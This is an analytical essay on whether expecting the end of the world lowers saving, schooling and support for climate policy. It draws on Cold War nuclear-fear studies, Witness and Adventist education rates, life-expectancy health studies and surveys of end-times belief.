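The decline in fear during the 1980s offers a rough test of the earlier estimates. Fear fell by 23 points, from 52% to 29%, and the cross-country slopes imply that US saving should have risen by 6 to 9 points. But Sheshinski and Tanzi, in *An Explanation of the Behavior of Personal Savings in the United States*, report that the personal saving rate was 5.4% in 1983 and averaged only 4% from 1985 to 1988. They suggest that one reason was the large share of wealth held by people over 65.

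Saving did not obviously recover after the Cold War ended, either. In 1991 the *Bulletin*'s editors moved the Clock back to 17 minutes, the setting Slemrod had used to represent no threat. But total private saving fell during the 1990s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Saving in the United States*. Other influences could have outweighed the effect of a safer world, and the official figures have the flaws that Hendershott and Peek identified. Still, if fear of war had been holding saving down by several points, a rise in saving should have been easier to see as that fear faded.

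Russett and colleagues (1994), in *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings*, returned to the US time series with the Clock and a newly compiled series of public polls. Adding the polls addressed the complaint that the Clock records only expert opinion. They found that expecting war significantly reduced saving in "much of the 1948-1993 era", though not all of it. Russett was also one of the researchers behind the 1990 survey.

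No independent team appears to have repeated the Russett and Slemrod survey or published a detailed critique of it. Later papers that cite it are about subjects such as terrorism, defense spending and the economic cost of catastrophes. Chow and colleagues fairly describe the Cold War findings as "tentative correlational evidence". They write at one point that fear of nuclear war went with higher saving, but this is a slip, because the original studies all report lower saving.

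Share prices offer another kind of evidence about how seriously people took the threat. Chow and colleagues cite Burdekin and Siklos, who studied daily share prices during the Cuban missile crisis and concluded that investors saw only a very small risk of nuclear war. They also cite David Finer, who found that shares fell further in companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the missiles in Cuba, so investors evidently noticed the danger even if they thought it remote. But share prices are a poor measure of the fear of annihilation, because moving from stocks to bonds gives an investor no protection from a war that makes both worthless. People who expected such a war could benefit from their money only by spending it beforehand, which would show up as lower saving.

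Chow and colleagues also point out that even a full-scale nuclear war might not kill everyone. People who expected to survive one had a reason to save more. The Cold War studies combine them with people who expected to die, so a small average effect could result from larger changes in opposite directions.

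## Two churches that expect the end, and how they treat education

Slemrod predicted that fear of catastrophe would reduce both saving and schooling, but the Cold War studies measured only saving. Comparing two American churches provides a rough test of the schooling prediction. Jehovah's Witnesses and Seventh-day Adventists both teach that the end is near without giving a date, yet Witnesses are less than half as likely as Adventists to have a college degree.

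Both churches trace back to the Millerites, the followers of the preacher William Miller. Pew Research Center's *A closer look at Seventh-day Adventists in America* recounts that after 1843 passed, the Millerites expected Christ to return in 1844. He did not, and some of those who kept their faith organized the Seventh-day Adventist Church in 1863. The Witnesses' link to Miller is less direct. In the 1870s, their founder, Charles Taze Russell, took many of his ideas about the end from preachers in other branches of the Adventist movement.

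### Degree rates in the two churches

NPR (2017) reported that only 9% of Witnesses get undergraduate degrees, compared with a national average of 30.4%. This comparison overstates the gap because the 9% excludes Witnesses with postgraduate degrees, who made up another 3% in the 2014 survey by Pew Research Center (2015). Counting both groups, 12% of Witnesses were college graduates, compared with 27% of all adults in the same survey, a gap of 15 points instead of 21.

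| Survey | Witnesses with a degree | Adventists with a degree | All US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2007 | 8% (211 people) | 20% (134 people) | 27% |
| Pew, 2014 | 12% (241 people) | 28% (164 people) | 27% |
| PRRI, 2023 | 9% | not listed | 35% |

The samples from the two churches are small, so the 2014 figures could be off by about 5 points for Witnesses and 8 for Adventists, allowing for Pew's weighting. Combining the two Pew surveys gives about 10% for Witnesses and 24% for Adventists. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, but it could easily explain the 3-point difference between Adventists and the country as a whole.

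The share of Adventists with degrees may also be higher or lower than Pew found. In *Who is the Average American Adventist?*, Osborn calculated that the 2007 data were consistent with any rate from 10% to 30%. Even with that much room for error, he could not reconcile Pew's results with a church-sponsored survey from about the same time.

Pew's newest education figures don't include either church. *Which U.S. religious groups are most highly educated?* (Tevington, 2026) takes them from interviews with 36,908 adults in 2023–24 and explains that some smaller denominations had too few respondents to report separately. The newer Witness figure in the table comes from PRRI, a US organization that surveys religion and politics. PRRI also found that 68% of Witnesses had no more than a high school education. But its estimates for the group are unstable. Its earlier report, *The 2020 Census of American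 Religion* (2021), put the degree rate at 20%. Adults don't lose their degrees, so a fall from 20% to 9% in three years must be mostly survey error. Even 20% is well below the national rate.

### Who joins and who leaves

The simplest alternative explanation for the gap is that the Witnesses attract people who were already unlikely to have a degree. According to Pew Research Center's *A closer look at Jehovah's Witnesses living in the U.S.*, 65% of adult Witnesses grew up in another faith. Someone who joined at 40 had probably finished school before hearing the church's advice on it.

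Converts account for at least 5 or 6 points of the 15-point gap between Witnesses and the national rate. Of every 100 Witnesses, 65 are converts and 12 have degrees. Even if all 12 graduates were converts, only about 18% of converts would have degrees, compared with 27% nationally. If converts had earned degrees at the national rate, nearly 18% of all Witnesses would have one, with no graduates among those raised in the church. The church may still have influenced the schooling of converts who joined as teenagers, but it can't have influenced the schooling of those who joined later in life.

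Race and ethnicity also account for part of the gap. PRRI found in 2023 that 38% of Witnesses were Hispanic, 32% white and 23% Black, and PRRI (2026) again found that about two-thirds were nonwhite. At 2023 degree rates, a group of white evangelicals, Black Protestants, Hispanic Protestants and a few others in the same proportions would be about 25% graduates. This explains 10 points of the 26-point gap between Witnesses and the country in PRRI's survey. Replacing white evangelicals with white mainline Protestants, and Hispanic Protestants with Hispanic Catholics, raises the estimate to about 30% and explains only 5 points.

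Some individual denominations also have degree rates about as low as the Witnesses'. NPR called the Witnesses' rate the lowest of any faith group, but that is true only when comparing broad religious traditions. In Pew's 2014 survey, 12% of members of the American Baptist Churches USA, a mainline denomination, were college graduates, as were 11% in the Church of God based in Cleveland, Tennessee.

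People leaving the church could produce the same pattern. Two-thirds of Americans raised as Witnesses no longer identify with the group. For example, 27 of 100 people raised as Witnesses might earn degrees, the same rate as other Americans. If 23 of those graduates and 43 of the other 73 people then left, 34 would remain, and 4 of them (12%) would have degrees, even though the church's teaching had stopped no one from studying. No survey has established that graduates leave at that rate, but Witness leaders do warn that college draws people out of the faith. The more accurate that warning is, the less we can infer from current members' degree rate about how many young Witnesses go to college.

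Low income is harder to interpret. In 2014, 48% of Witnesses had household incomes below $30,000, compared with 37% of Adventists and 35% of all adults. Poor parents find it harder to pay for college, but people without degrees also earn less. Adjusting for a member's own income would therefore remove part of any effect the church has on education. Researchers would need to know the parents' income, which these surveys didn't record.

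Immigration probably explains little of the difference in education between the churches. In Pew Research Center's *Age distribution among Jehovah's Witnesses by educational group*, 32% of the 130 Witnesses with a high school education or less were immigrants. *Adventist Review* gives a figure of 36% for all Adventists, whose degree rate was close to the national average. However, immigrants' schooling varies widely by country of origin, and Adventists include more people of Asian descent than Witnesses do.

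### Two arguments against college

According to NPR, Witness leaders discouraged college because they thought it endangers faith and wastes time that Witnesses could spend converting people before the end. In a video on the church's website, Anthony Morris III, then a member of the Governing Body that leads the Witnesses, warned parents that eloquent professors would try to reshape their children's thinking. He added that regular contact with non-believers can "erode thinking and convictions." Morris's quoted warnings concern the danger to faith, while the argument about time comes from the reporter's summary of the church's thinking.

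Only the argument about time depends on the end being near, since a church that expected the world to last forever could still worry about professors. Families used both arguments. Zachary Linderer, who wanted to study science, remembered his father saying that science had dragged people "right out of the organization". He left high school a few credits short of graduating and later trained as an electrician. When Amber McGee told her mother that she enjoyed history, her mother replied that it would be of no use in the paradise to come. This resembles the horizon effect, except that McGee's mother expected her daughter to live on in a world where knowing history had no value. NPR heard from more than 100 former Witnesses, who probably have more complaints about the church than those who stayed.

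The two arguments would rule out different kinds of study. If the problem is time, a four-year degree taken online at home is as wasteful as one taken on campus. But an online degree or a college run by the church is much safer if the problem is professors and classmates.

Adventists chose to run colleges. In 2011 Osborn counted 14 fully accredited Adventist colleges and universities in the United States. Adventist News' *Adventists often stay Adventist, Pew survey shows* describes the church's schools as probably one of the largest parochial systems in the world. In the same article, Debra Brill, a church vice president, says that Adventist education runs from birth through higher education and helps keep members in the church for life. These colleges remove much of the danger to faith, but a degree still takes about as long at an Adventist university as anywhere else. The Adventists' degree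 rate suggests that believing the end is near, without setting a date for it, doesn't by itself keep people out of college.

Expecting the end of the world doesn't necessarily make a degree a bad investment. Suppose a degree costs a student five years of a high school graduate's pay, including fees and lost earnings, and then raises her pay by half of a high school graduate's wage for 40 years. Ignoring interest, she breaks even after ten years of work. In the 2011 experiment, where Adventists showed ordinary patience over four weeks, their average answer implied about a 1.7% chance each year that the world would end. At that risk, she can expect to benefit from about 27 of the 40 years, so the degree repays more than two and a half times its cost. It stops being worthwhile only when she puts the risk at about 6.6% a year, or roughly an even chance of the end within ten years. At a 3% interest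 rate, the threshold is a little under 4% a year.

Witnesses may well be above that threshold, but none of the education surveys measured how soon they expect the end. The main weakness in using Adventists as a comparison group is therefore that the two churches could differ in how strongly they hold the belief as well as in what they teach about college.

Expecting the end can also discourage study because time spent in college is time not spent preaching, which might save someone before it is too late. Preaching matters more to Witnesses than to most Christians, judging by the 76% who share their faith at least weekly, compared with 26% of US Christians. Fortune (2023) reported that for about a century members had to report their preaching hours, which helped determine who rose to leadership, until the church dropped the requirement for ordinary members in November 2023. But a church can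 value preaching for reasons other than expecting the end, and preaching doesn't have to displace college. Latter-day Saints send many of their young people on missions, yet 34% had degrees in Pew's 2014 survey.

Witnesses also abstain from voting, even though voting takes little time. This suggests that they keep their distance from secular institutions in general, which could discourage college even among members who never think about how long a degree takes to pay off.

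### Conservative Protestants and schooling

Research on other conservative Protestants uses better methods but doesn't measure end-times belief. Alfred Darnell and Darren Sherkat, in *The Impact of Protestant Fundamentalism on Educational Attainment* (1997), used a survey that first interviewed American high school seniors and their parents in 1965. They found that young people with fundamentalist beliefs, or with fundamentalist parents, completed less schooling than others from similar social backgrounds. Because the survey followed the same people over time, it comes closer than Pew's tables to showing that the beliefs came first.

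The main measure of belief was whether people considered the Bible free of error. Many people who hold that view also expect Christ to return soon, but they may distrust universities because of evolution or sexual morality. So the result fits the argument about faith at least as well as the argument about time.

The economist Evelyn Lehrer found that American women raised as conservative Protestants completed less schooling than those raised as mainline Protestants. But within the conservative group, women who had often attended services as teenagers completed about a year more than those who had not. If sermons about a near end were the main reason for the shortfall, the girls who heard the most sermons should have had the least schooling. Attendance may also bring discipline and helpful adults, which could hide a smaller effect of the teaching. Lehrer also studied women's wages, but they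 are an even less direct test of whether people expected a future worth studying for, because they also depend on decisions about marriage, children and hours of work.

### The August 2025 update

The Witnesses' leaders have since changed how they talk about education. On August 22, 2025, the Governing Body released an update on "Bible principles that can help us make wise decisions about additional secular education". That description presents further study as a decision members can make, which is softer than Morris's warnings. It doesn't endorse college or mention any change in teaching about the end. According to Ground News (2025), the blog Friendly Atheist, a critic of the church, went further and announced that Witnesses now say college is OK after decades of saying the opposite.

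The update could be a natural experiment because it changed the church's advice on education but not its teaching that the end is near. If many more young Witnesses now enroll in college, the old advice was holding them back, and their belief that time is short was not enough on its own to keep them from enrolling. Researchers could compare Witnesses who were 17 or 18 just before the update with those who were that age just after it, and use Adventists of the same ages to account for changes in college costs and the job market.

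If enrollment did not rise, the result would be harder to interpret, because young Witnesses might still think time is too short, their parents might still disapprove, or their families might not have the money.

Such a study would be hard to carry out. It would need about 325 young Witnesses before the change and as many after it to have a good chance of detecting a rise in enrollment from 12% to 20%. Pew's 2014 sample had about 36 Witnesses under 30. The study would also have to include people who grew up as Witnesses and then left. Otherwise, the share of Witnesses with degrees could rise because more graduates stayed in the church, even if no one got more education.

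The church made other changes within two years of this one. Less than two years earlier, it had stopped requiring members to report preaching hours, which may have freed time for study. In September 2026, according to *JW Global News*, it adjusted its position on blood components. A young Witness who sees several strict rules loosen may become less committed, or may start to doubt that the end is as close as the leaders teach. Enrollment within a year or two of August 2025 would best isolate the effect of this change, because degrees will take until about 2030 to appear, and more rules may have changed by then.

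### How much of the gap comes from expecting the end

Converts account for at least 5 or 6 points of the 15-point gap in 2014 between the shares of Witnesses and other Americans with degrees, and many of them finished school before they joined. That leaves at most 9 or 10 points among people raised in the church, and the figure is that high only if none of them had a degree. The remainder also reflects family poverty, fear of professors, pressure to preach and graduates leaving the church. Expecting the end probably accounts for a few points at most, and the data are also consistent with no direct effect.

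The belief may have affected education more through leaders' advice than through each member's own calculations. Witness leaders discouraged college because, they said, little time remained, and parents who trusted them withheld support from children like Linderer, who wanted to go. Adventist leaders also expected the end, but they built universities.

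## When people learn that their own lives will be shorter or longer

Comparing churches can't isolate how expecting the end affects schooling. Health research comes closer, because a gene, a new drug or safer childbirth can change how long people expect to live without changing their religion or politics. Economists have measured how people then change their schooling and saving.

### Inheriting Huntington's disease

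Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disorder that usually appears in middle age and leads to an early death. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the mutation. In *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) compared people with the same initial risk, some of whom had the mutation and some of whom did not. Those with the mutation completed less education and job training.

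Chance determines which children inherit the mutation, so carriers and non-carriers should match on average in family income, upbringing and the experience of watching a parent fall ill. They should therefore be much better matched than members of different churches.

Oster and her colleagues estimate that college attendance falls by about 1% for every 1% of life expectancy a person loses, an elasticity of about 1.0. At that rate, if young people expected to live another 40 years instead of 60, their college attendance would fall by about a third, for example from 60% to 40%.

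Some of this effect probably comes from the illness itself. Huntington's disease ends careers years before it kills, so it cuts the time a person can use a degree by more than it cuts their life. Early symptoms can also make study harder, and so could dread of the disease. Expecting a sudden death at the same age might therefore discourage schooling less.

The diagnosis also has to change what people believe. Many people at risk never take the test, although it is accurate and fairly cheap. According to NBER's *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2012), a summary of another paper by the same three researchers, untested people greatly underestimate their chance of having the disease. A carrier who thinks she is probably healthy has little reason to leave college.

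### Safer childbirth in Sri Lanka

In 1946, 1.8 Sri Lankan mothers died for every 100 live births. Women had about five children each, so a girl faced roughly a 9% chance of eventually dying in childbirth. By 1953, maternal deaths had fallen to 0.5 per 100 live births, after the government expanded free maternity care, provided ambulances and sprayed against malaria, which makes childbirth more dangerous. In *Life Expectancy and Human Capital Investments* (2009), Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney calculated that this decline added 1.5 years to the time a 15-year-old girl could expect to live before age 65.

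The researchers tested whether girls' education gained more on boys' in districts where childbirth had become much safer. For example, literacy might rise by 15 points among girls and 11 among boys in a district where childbirth became much safer, and by 14 and 11 points in one where it became only slightly safer. Girls would then gain 4 points on boys in the first district and 3 in the second, so the estimated effect would be 1 point. Comparing girls with boys removes the influence of new schools or better child health, as long as these helped both sexes equally. Maternal deaths suit this test because they occur after women have left school and the danger doesn't make schoolgirls ill.

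The fall in maternal deaths raised literacy among girls aged 5 to 19 by about 1.1 percentage points, a third of their gain relative to boys in those years. It had no clear effect on women who were 25 to 44 in 1953, who were already too old to be learning to read.

Daughters might also have done better because their own mothers survived. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney tested this by assuming an extreme case in which no girl who lost her mother learned to read, while boys were unaffected. Even then, the fall in maternal deaths would have raised girls' literacy by only 0.5 points.

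The statistical evidence is weaker than the design. The main literacy estimate, based on only nineteen districts, falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.06). The estimate is 0.88, and its standard error rose from 0.45 to 0.72 when the researchers recalculated it by leaving out one district at a time. Most of their alternative versions of the analysis gave a larger effect, but several of those were also imprecise.

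The estimate for years of schooling comes from the 1971 census, which lacked the answer for 23% of people. The raw data show no effect. After a statistical correction for the missing answers, the estimated gain for girls was 0.17 years on average. That correction rests on strong assumptions, and a method that avoids them couldn't establish whether the effect was positive. The 1946 and 1953 censuses offer some support, because their counts of young people who were students imply a gain of 0.23 years. The 0.17-year estimate equals 0.11 years of schooling, or about a month of classes, for each extra year of expected life.

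### HIV drugs in Malawi

In *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment*, Baranov and Kohler (2018) studied saving as well as schooling. Malawi's government began offering free HIV drugs in 2004, and the drugs reached clinics in three rural survey areas shortly before 2008. The median distance to treatment fell from 27 kilometers to about 9. Roads there are poor and vehicles are few, so a few kilometers can determine whether a patient gets the drugs.

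The researchers followed 1,379 adults interviewed in 2006, 2008 and 2010, and compared changes among those who lived near a clinic offering the drugs with changes among those farther away. The clinics already existed and hired no extra staff, so the drugs were the main change.

In 2006, only 22% of the sample had any savings. By 2010, people who lived about 6 kilometers closer to the drugs were 10 percentage points more likely to have some. Families closer to the drugs also spent about $2.50 more per child on education every three months, an 80% increase over the average. Their children completed about 0.3 more years of school, or one extra grade for every three children. Neither spending on children's clothes nor reported earnings rose, so a general rise in prosperity is unlikely to explain these differences.

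Only 4% of the sample had HIV, but the others had reason to fear catching it. Before treatment arrived, respondents on average put their chance of dying within five years at 39%, about four times the actual risk for people in their late thirties. Baranov and Kohler estimate that living 6 kilometers closer to treatment added about six years to how long people expected to live. Among people who had tested negative, the effect on having savings was at least as large as in the full sample, but the effect on education spending was 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant.

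Saving had already risen in 2008, when the drugs had been available for an average of seven months, but the researchers' overall index of beliefs about death did not clearly improve until 2010. People did become more optimistic by 2008 about surviving with HIV, and that may be why they saved more. Or they may have saved more because they were less worried, since people near the drugs also reported better mental health and worked more on their farms. The survey didn't ask about savings before 2006, so Baranov and Kohler had to estimate earlier trends from other data. They found no sign that people near the clinics were already pulling ahead.

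In theory, expecting a longer life could raise or lower saving. People who expect to reach old age need money for it, but they may also work for longer. Once a disease becomes treatable, they may save less for medical bills and funerals, or save more to pay for schooling that now looks worthwhile. In Malawi, the study found that saving rose overall. Malawi is a poor country with few pensions and little credit, so the effect could easily be different in the United States.

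The schooling result is easier to compare with other work. AIDS had shortened women's lives more than men's, so treatment added about 3.3 more years to girls' lives than to boys'. Among older children, girls' schooling rose by 0.38 years more than boys'. That is 0.12 years of schooling per extra year of life, almost the same as in Sri Lanka. Baranov and Kohler also cite a 2013 estimate of 0.17 by Hansen. The Malawi and Sri Lanka figures are closer than their margins of error would lead us to expect, but three separate estimates all find that schooling rises with life expectancy.

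### Pessimism about survival in the United States

Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019), in *YOLO*, surveyed about 4,500 Americans and found that younger adults underestimate their chances of survival. Pessimists were more likely to save nothing, even after controlling for income, education and financial literacy. In a model of lifetime saving that used the survey answers, the young saved 26% less than they would have if they had known the true odds.

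The 26% is a prediction, since nobody observed how much these people would have saved with accurate beliefs. It also assumes that people believe the probabilities they state. In an earlier draft, Heimer and colleagues reported that 38-year-old men underestimated their chance of surviving one more year by over ten percentage points. A man who faced such a risk every year could expect to live only about another decade. Yet when the survey asked for an age instead of a probability, 28-year-old women expected to live to 84, only two years short of the official projection. If people plan around the age they give, their pessimism would reduce saving far less. In the draft's version of the model, the shortfall was 10%.

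Stated beliefs were also hard to change. Heimer and colleagues gave half the respondents the actual survival odds for someone of about their age and sex, and this made no strong difference to their answers. Baranov and Kohler describe a similar result from Malawi, where Rebecca Thornton found that learning the result of an HIV test changed people's beliefs about their infection only briefly, and detected no effect on saving. Receiving a single piece of news evidently affects people less than living near a clinic that keeps their neighbors alive.

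### One person's death and everyone's end

A person who dies early leaves behind children, banks, schools and a working currency. If everyone died together, the heirs would die too, as Slemrod pointed out about nuclear war.

This should make saving fall further when people expect a shared ending. In the simple saving model, a woman who is certain of reaching the later period saves 0.25. The model can be extended by adding a daughter who would inherit her savings if she died. Apart from any inheritance, the daughter has the same later income of 0.5, and the mother cares about her daughter's spending half as much as her own. If the mother has an 80% chance of surviving, she saves 0.21. If the 20% risk is instead that the world ends and kills them both, she saves 0.17. At a 60% chance of survival, she saves 0.17 if only her own life is at risk and 0.06 if the world might end. If she cared about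 her daughter's spending as much as her own, the risk of dying from an illness would not reduce her saving at all.

Illness also gives people reasons to save that a shared ending doesn't, such as medical bills and funerals. Studies of personal health risk may therefore understate how much a shared ending would reduce saving. But they may also overstate it, because one patient's diagnosis doesn't change interest rates. If much of a country stopped saving, banks and borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract money, and some people would start saving again.

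Expecting to die early and expecting the world to end should have similar effects on a student's own schooling, because she can't leave her skills to anyone. Baranov and Kohler make this point about skills to explain why education should respond more strongly than physical wealth to a change in life expectancy. Expecting the world to end should have only a slightly larger effect, because a mother's education also benefits her children, and those benefits could continue after her death but not after the end of the world.

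The difference between expecting one's own death and expecting the end of the world is greater when parents pay for their children's education. A father with a fatal illness can still expect a healthy child to benefit from college for decades, but a father who expects the world to end cannot. The Malawi study comes closest to the end-times case because the drugs lengthened the expected lives of parents and children together.

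These comparisons assume that nothing survives the ending. In a transformation that people live through, money may keep its value while skills lose theirs, or the reverse. Saving and schooling could then move in opposite directions, and studies of early death can't show which would rise.

Believers may also respond less to a prophecy than they would to a diagnosis, which would make every effect smaller. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney calculate that safer childbirth was equivalent to cutting a girl's yearly risk of death by 0.17 percentage points, and girls' schooling rose by 0.17 years. The Adventists' answers in the 2011 experiment imply about a 1.7% chance of the end each year, ten times the size of that cut. If schooling responded in proportion, Adventists would complete about 1.7 fewer years than other people, enough to explain much of the Witnesses' schooling gap. But American Adventists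 earn degrees at close to the national rate.

This may be partly because the Sri Lankan estimate doesn't apply to a country where the law keeps children in school well into their teens, and Adventist colleges may make up some of the loss. Many Adventists who say the end may come in their lifetimes also probably don't plan around it as they would around a doctor's warning.

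## Belief in the Second Coming and support for climate policy

Saving and schooling mostly benefit the people who make the sacrifice, or their children. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions costs people money now and mostly benefits strangers several decades later, so its value depends on how long society will last. Barker and Bearce (2013) argued in *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance* that Americans who believe in Christ's return expect society to have a shorter future, and that this helps explain why the country's support for government action on climate change is weak.

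### Believers and nonbelievers in 2007

The two political scientists used the 2007 Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a national survey. According to HuffPost's *Climate Change Study*, 56% of respondents and 75% of Republicans said they believed in the Second Coming. Respondents also rated on a four-point scale how strongly they agreed that global warming requires immediate government action to prevent environmental devastation and catastrophic loss of life for future generations.

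Believers were over 12 percentage points less likely than nonbelievers to agree strongly, and over 10 points more likely to disagree. Barker and Bearce calculated these gaps after adjusting for political ideology, demographic traits, belief in the Bible's authority and distrust of the media. They used media distrust as a proxy for doubt that the climate is changing, which they had not measured directly.

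Politics explains part of the original gap, but it is unclear how much. Nature World News (2013) reported that the effect rose by almost 20 percent when the researchers left out party, ideology and media distrust. If that means the gap was almost 20 points without those controls, the three traits account for about two-fifths of it. If it means the 12-point gap grew by a fifth, to about 14 points, they account for about a sixth.

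### A shorter horizon for everyone

Barker and Bearce's explanation is a version of the horizon effect in which people consider humanity's future instead of their own. In a passage that Religion & Liberty Online's *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation?* quotes, they compare believers to actuaries who estimate a shorter life expectancy for the planet than other people do. Protecting the Earth for later generations would then seem futile to them.

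Even a believer who is uncertain about the end has reason to discount distant benefits. At the 1.7% yearly risk implied by the Adventists' answers in 2011, a benefit due in fifty years has only a 42% chance of reaching anyone. Suppose a climate policy costs $1 now and brings $2 in benefits in fifty years, ignoring interest. Someone who is sure the world will last should support it, but the believer should not, because the benefit is worth only about $0.85 to them. But a rule that cleans up a river within two years loses only about 3% of its value to the same believer.

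The horizon explanation therefore predicts a wide gap between believers and nonbelievers on policies with distant benefits and almost none on policies with quick benefits. Barker and Bearce checked attitudes to other policies and concluded that people with shorter horizons often resist paying now for hypothetical benefits later. Such a check is most useful when it includes policies with quick benefits. If believers oppose those just as strongly, dislike of government explains their opposition better than a short horizon does.

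### Returning someday or returning soon

The survey asked whether Jesus will return to Earth "someday", a much weaker claim than that he will return soon. Joe Carter of Religion & Liberty Online pointed out that the Second Coming has been in the Nicene Creed since 381, so almost any traditional Christian would answer yes. A person who expects the return in ten thousand years would also answer yes, and would still have reason to worry about the climate in 2070.

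Far fewer Americans expect the end soon, although the number depends on the question. In a 2012 PRRI poll reported by Religion News Service, 15% expected the world to end in their lifetimes as the Book of Revelation predicts. Even if all of them were among the 56% who believed in the Second Coming, they would be only about a quarter of believers. To produce the whole 12-point gap by themselves, they would have to be about 45 points less likely than nonbelievers to agree strongly. In other polling, however, about four in ten Americans expected Jesus to return by 2050, and a group that large could produce the gap with a difference of about 17 points.

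Because the survey did not ask when Jesus would return, its results could also hide a strong effect. If only believers who expect an early return resist climate policy, averaging them with other believers makes the belief look less important than it is for them. The survey data cannot distinguish this possibility from a general difference between traditional Christians and other people.

Carter also objected that most secular people expect humanity to die out eventually, while Christians expect to live forever on the Earth. The first point is weak, since an extinction millions of years away has no bearing on a fifty-year policy. The second is more relevant, but believers may see less need to protect the Earth if they expect God to restore it, or feel more attached to it if they expect to live on it. The length of their time horizon alone therefore doesn't determine whether they support climate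 policy.

### Four claims in one question

The wording about climate change is another problem. Robin Veldman, a religious studies scholar who had spent 14 months interviewing conservative Christians, criticized it in *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?*, published in Religion Dispatches. She counted four claims in the statement: that global warming is a problem, that government should deal with it, that government should act immediately, and that the purpose is to prevent catastrophe. Someone who rejects any one of these claims may disagree with the whole statement.

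Many of the Christians Veldman met distrusted government for reasons unrelated to the end times, such as the removal of prayer from public schools. One woman told her that government should stay out of the matter because "They screw everything up." Participants in all nine of Veldman's focus groups also thought scientists were predicting that climate change would end the world, and rejected this because they believed the Bible, not science, foretells how the world will end. The word "catastrophic" could have put such people off, as alarming climate messages sometimes put off other audiences.

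These objections matter because the horizon explanation applies only to people who accept that the climate is changing but see no point in paying to stop it. Distrust of the media is a crude way to separate them from people who think the problem is exaggerated or invented. Barker and Bearce also measured only two religious beliefs, belief in the Second Coming and belief in the literal truth of the Bible. Veldman suspected that a survey covering more beliefs, including suspicion of science from disputes about evolution, would have found only a modest role for belief in the end times.

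### Premillennialist clergy in the late 1980s

Earlier surveys measured premillennialism, which is closer to what the horizon explanation requires. Guth and Kellstedt summarized a 1988–89 survey of Protestant clergy in *How Green Is My Pulpit?* Half of the premillennialists favored stricter environmental controls even if that meant higher prices and fewer jobs, compared with 90% of other clergy. Only 27% of premillennialists often addressed environmental issues in their ministry, compared with 62% of the others.

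The 40-point gap is much wider than the one Barker and Bearce found, but it isn't adjusted for other factors, and religious identity divided the same clergy even more. Of those who identified with the fundamentalist movement, 45% favored stricter controls, compared with 94% of religious liberals. Guth and Kellstedt found that theology and identification with a religious movement each separately explained some of the difference. The gap also concerns environmental rules in general. Many of these reduce pollution within a few years, so believing that time is short gives clergy little reason to oppose those rules.

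*Faith and the Environment* (Guth et al., 1995) analyzed four surveys, covering clergy, religious activists, political donors and the general public, and found that "conservative eschatology" was by far the strongest religious predictor of environmental attitudes. Eschatology is teaching about the end of the world, but the study's category also included biblical literalism. Biblical literalists may oppose environmentalism for other reasons, such as the Genesis passage on human dominion or the fact that environmentalists also tend to accept evolution. The result is therefore good evidence that a conservative set of beliefs went with weaker support for environmental policy, but poorer evidence that expecting the end was the belief responsible.

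### Climate concern in Pew's 2022 survey

Pew tested the same idea in its April 2022 survey. *How Religion Intersects With Americans’ Views on the Environment* (Alper, 2022) reported how many people in each group considered climate change an extremely or very serious problem.

| Group | Extremely or very serious |
|---|---|
| Not living in the end times | 62% |
| Living in the end times | 51% |
| Living in the end times and premillennialist | 40% |
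| Democrats and Democratic leaners | 83% |
| Republicans and Republican leaners | 25% |
| No religious affiliation | 70% |
| Historically Black Protestant churches | 68% |
| Evangelical Protestants | 34% |

Premillennialists account for most of the 11-point gap in the share who consider climate change very serious between people who think they are living in the end times and people who don't. Of all Americans, 39% hold the belief, including 14% who are premillennialists. This implies that about 57% of the remaining believers consider climate change very serious, only 5 points below the figure for people who reject the belief. The horizon explanation fits this pattern poorly, because anyone who thinks the last days have begun should have a short horizon, whatever their view of the millennium. Premillennialists have an extra reason for resignation, since they expect the world to keep getting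 worse. They may also simply be more conservative.

Party affiliation alone could produce a gap of this size. Republicans are 58 points less likely than Democrats to consider climate change very serious, so an 11-point difference would appear if end-times believers were just 19 points more Republican than other people. When Alper compared people alike in age, gender, education, race, income and religion, the party gap was still 54 points.

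Religious differences mostly disappeared in the same analysis. Evangelicals are 36 points less likely than unaffiliated people to consider climate change very serious, but only 5 points less likely with party and the other traits held constant. People with high religious commitment remained 10 points less concerned than those with low commitment. The analysis did not include end-times belief, so it can't isolate that belief's effect. But if the effect were large, groups that hold the belief much more often than others should have still differed widely from them in their concern about climate change.

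Black Protestants are the clearest exception to the horizon explanation. Three-quarters of them say we are living in the end times, yet they are twice as likely as evangelicals to consider climate change very serious. They are also the group most likely to say they want to live the best life they can now and not worry too much about the future. Evan Berry noted in *Social climates beyond belief and doubt* (2020), his review of Veldman's book for The Immanent Frame, that Black Protestants and white evangelicals have similar theology but starkly different opinions on climate. He pointed to race and experience of environmental harm as likelier causes of the difference. End-times belief might still reduce concern somewhat within each group, but it doesn't determine which groups are worried.

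People who are more concerned about the future in general also tend to be more concerned about the climate. Of those willing to make sacrifices now to help future generations, 70% considered climate change very serious, compared with 57% of those who preferred to live for the present. This 13-point gap is also not adjusted for other differences between the groups, and people who already worry about the climate may say they would make sacrifices because of that worry.

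The reasons evangelicals gave for being unconcerned were more varied. About a third of all evangelicals said climate change was not a serious problem because the world has much bigger ones, 29% said it was not serious because God controls the climate, and only 15% said it isn't happening. Believing that God is in control is different from believing that time is short, and *Telling Americans God is In Control of Earth's Future Saps Their Concern*, published by Springer Nature Communities, describes evidence that belief in God's control can reduce concern by itself.

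### Evangelicals in a Georgia town

Surveys can show that two beliefs go together, but researchers have to interview people to find out how they connect them. Veldman did fieldwork in a small town in Georgia in 2011 and 2012. According to a book review from the Society for U.S. Intellectual History, she interviewed active members of premillennialist churches and of amillennialist ones, which do not expect a literal thousand-year reign. If premillennialism caused apathy about the climate, the two groups should have differed.

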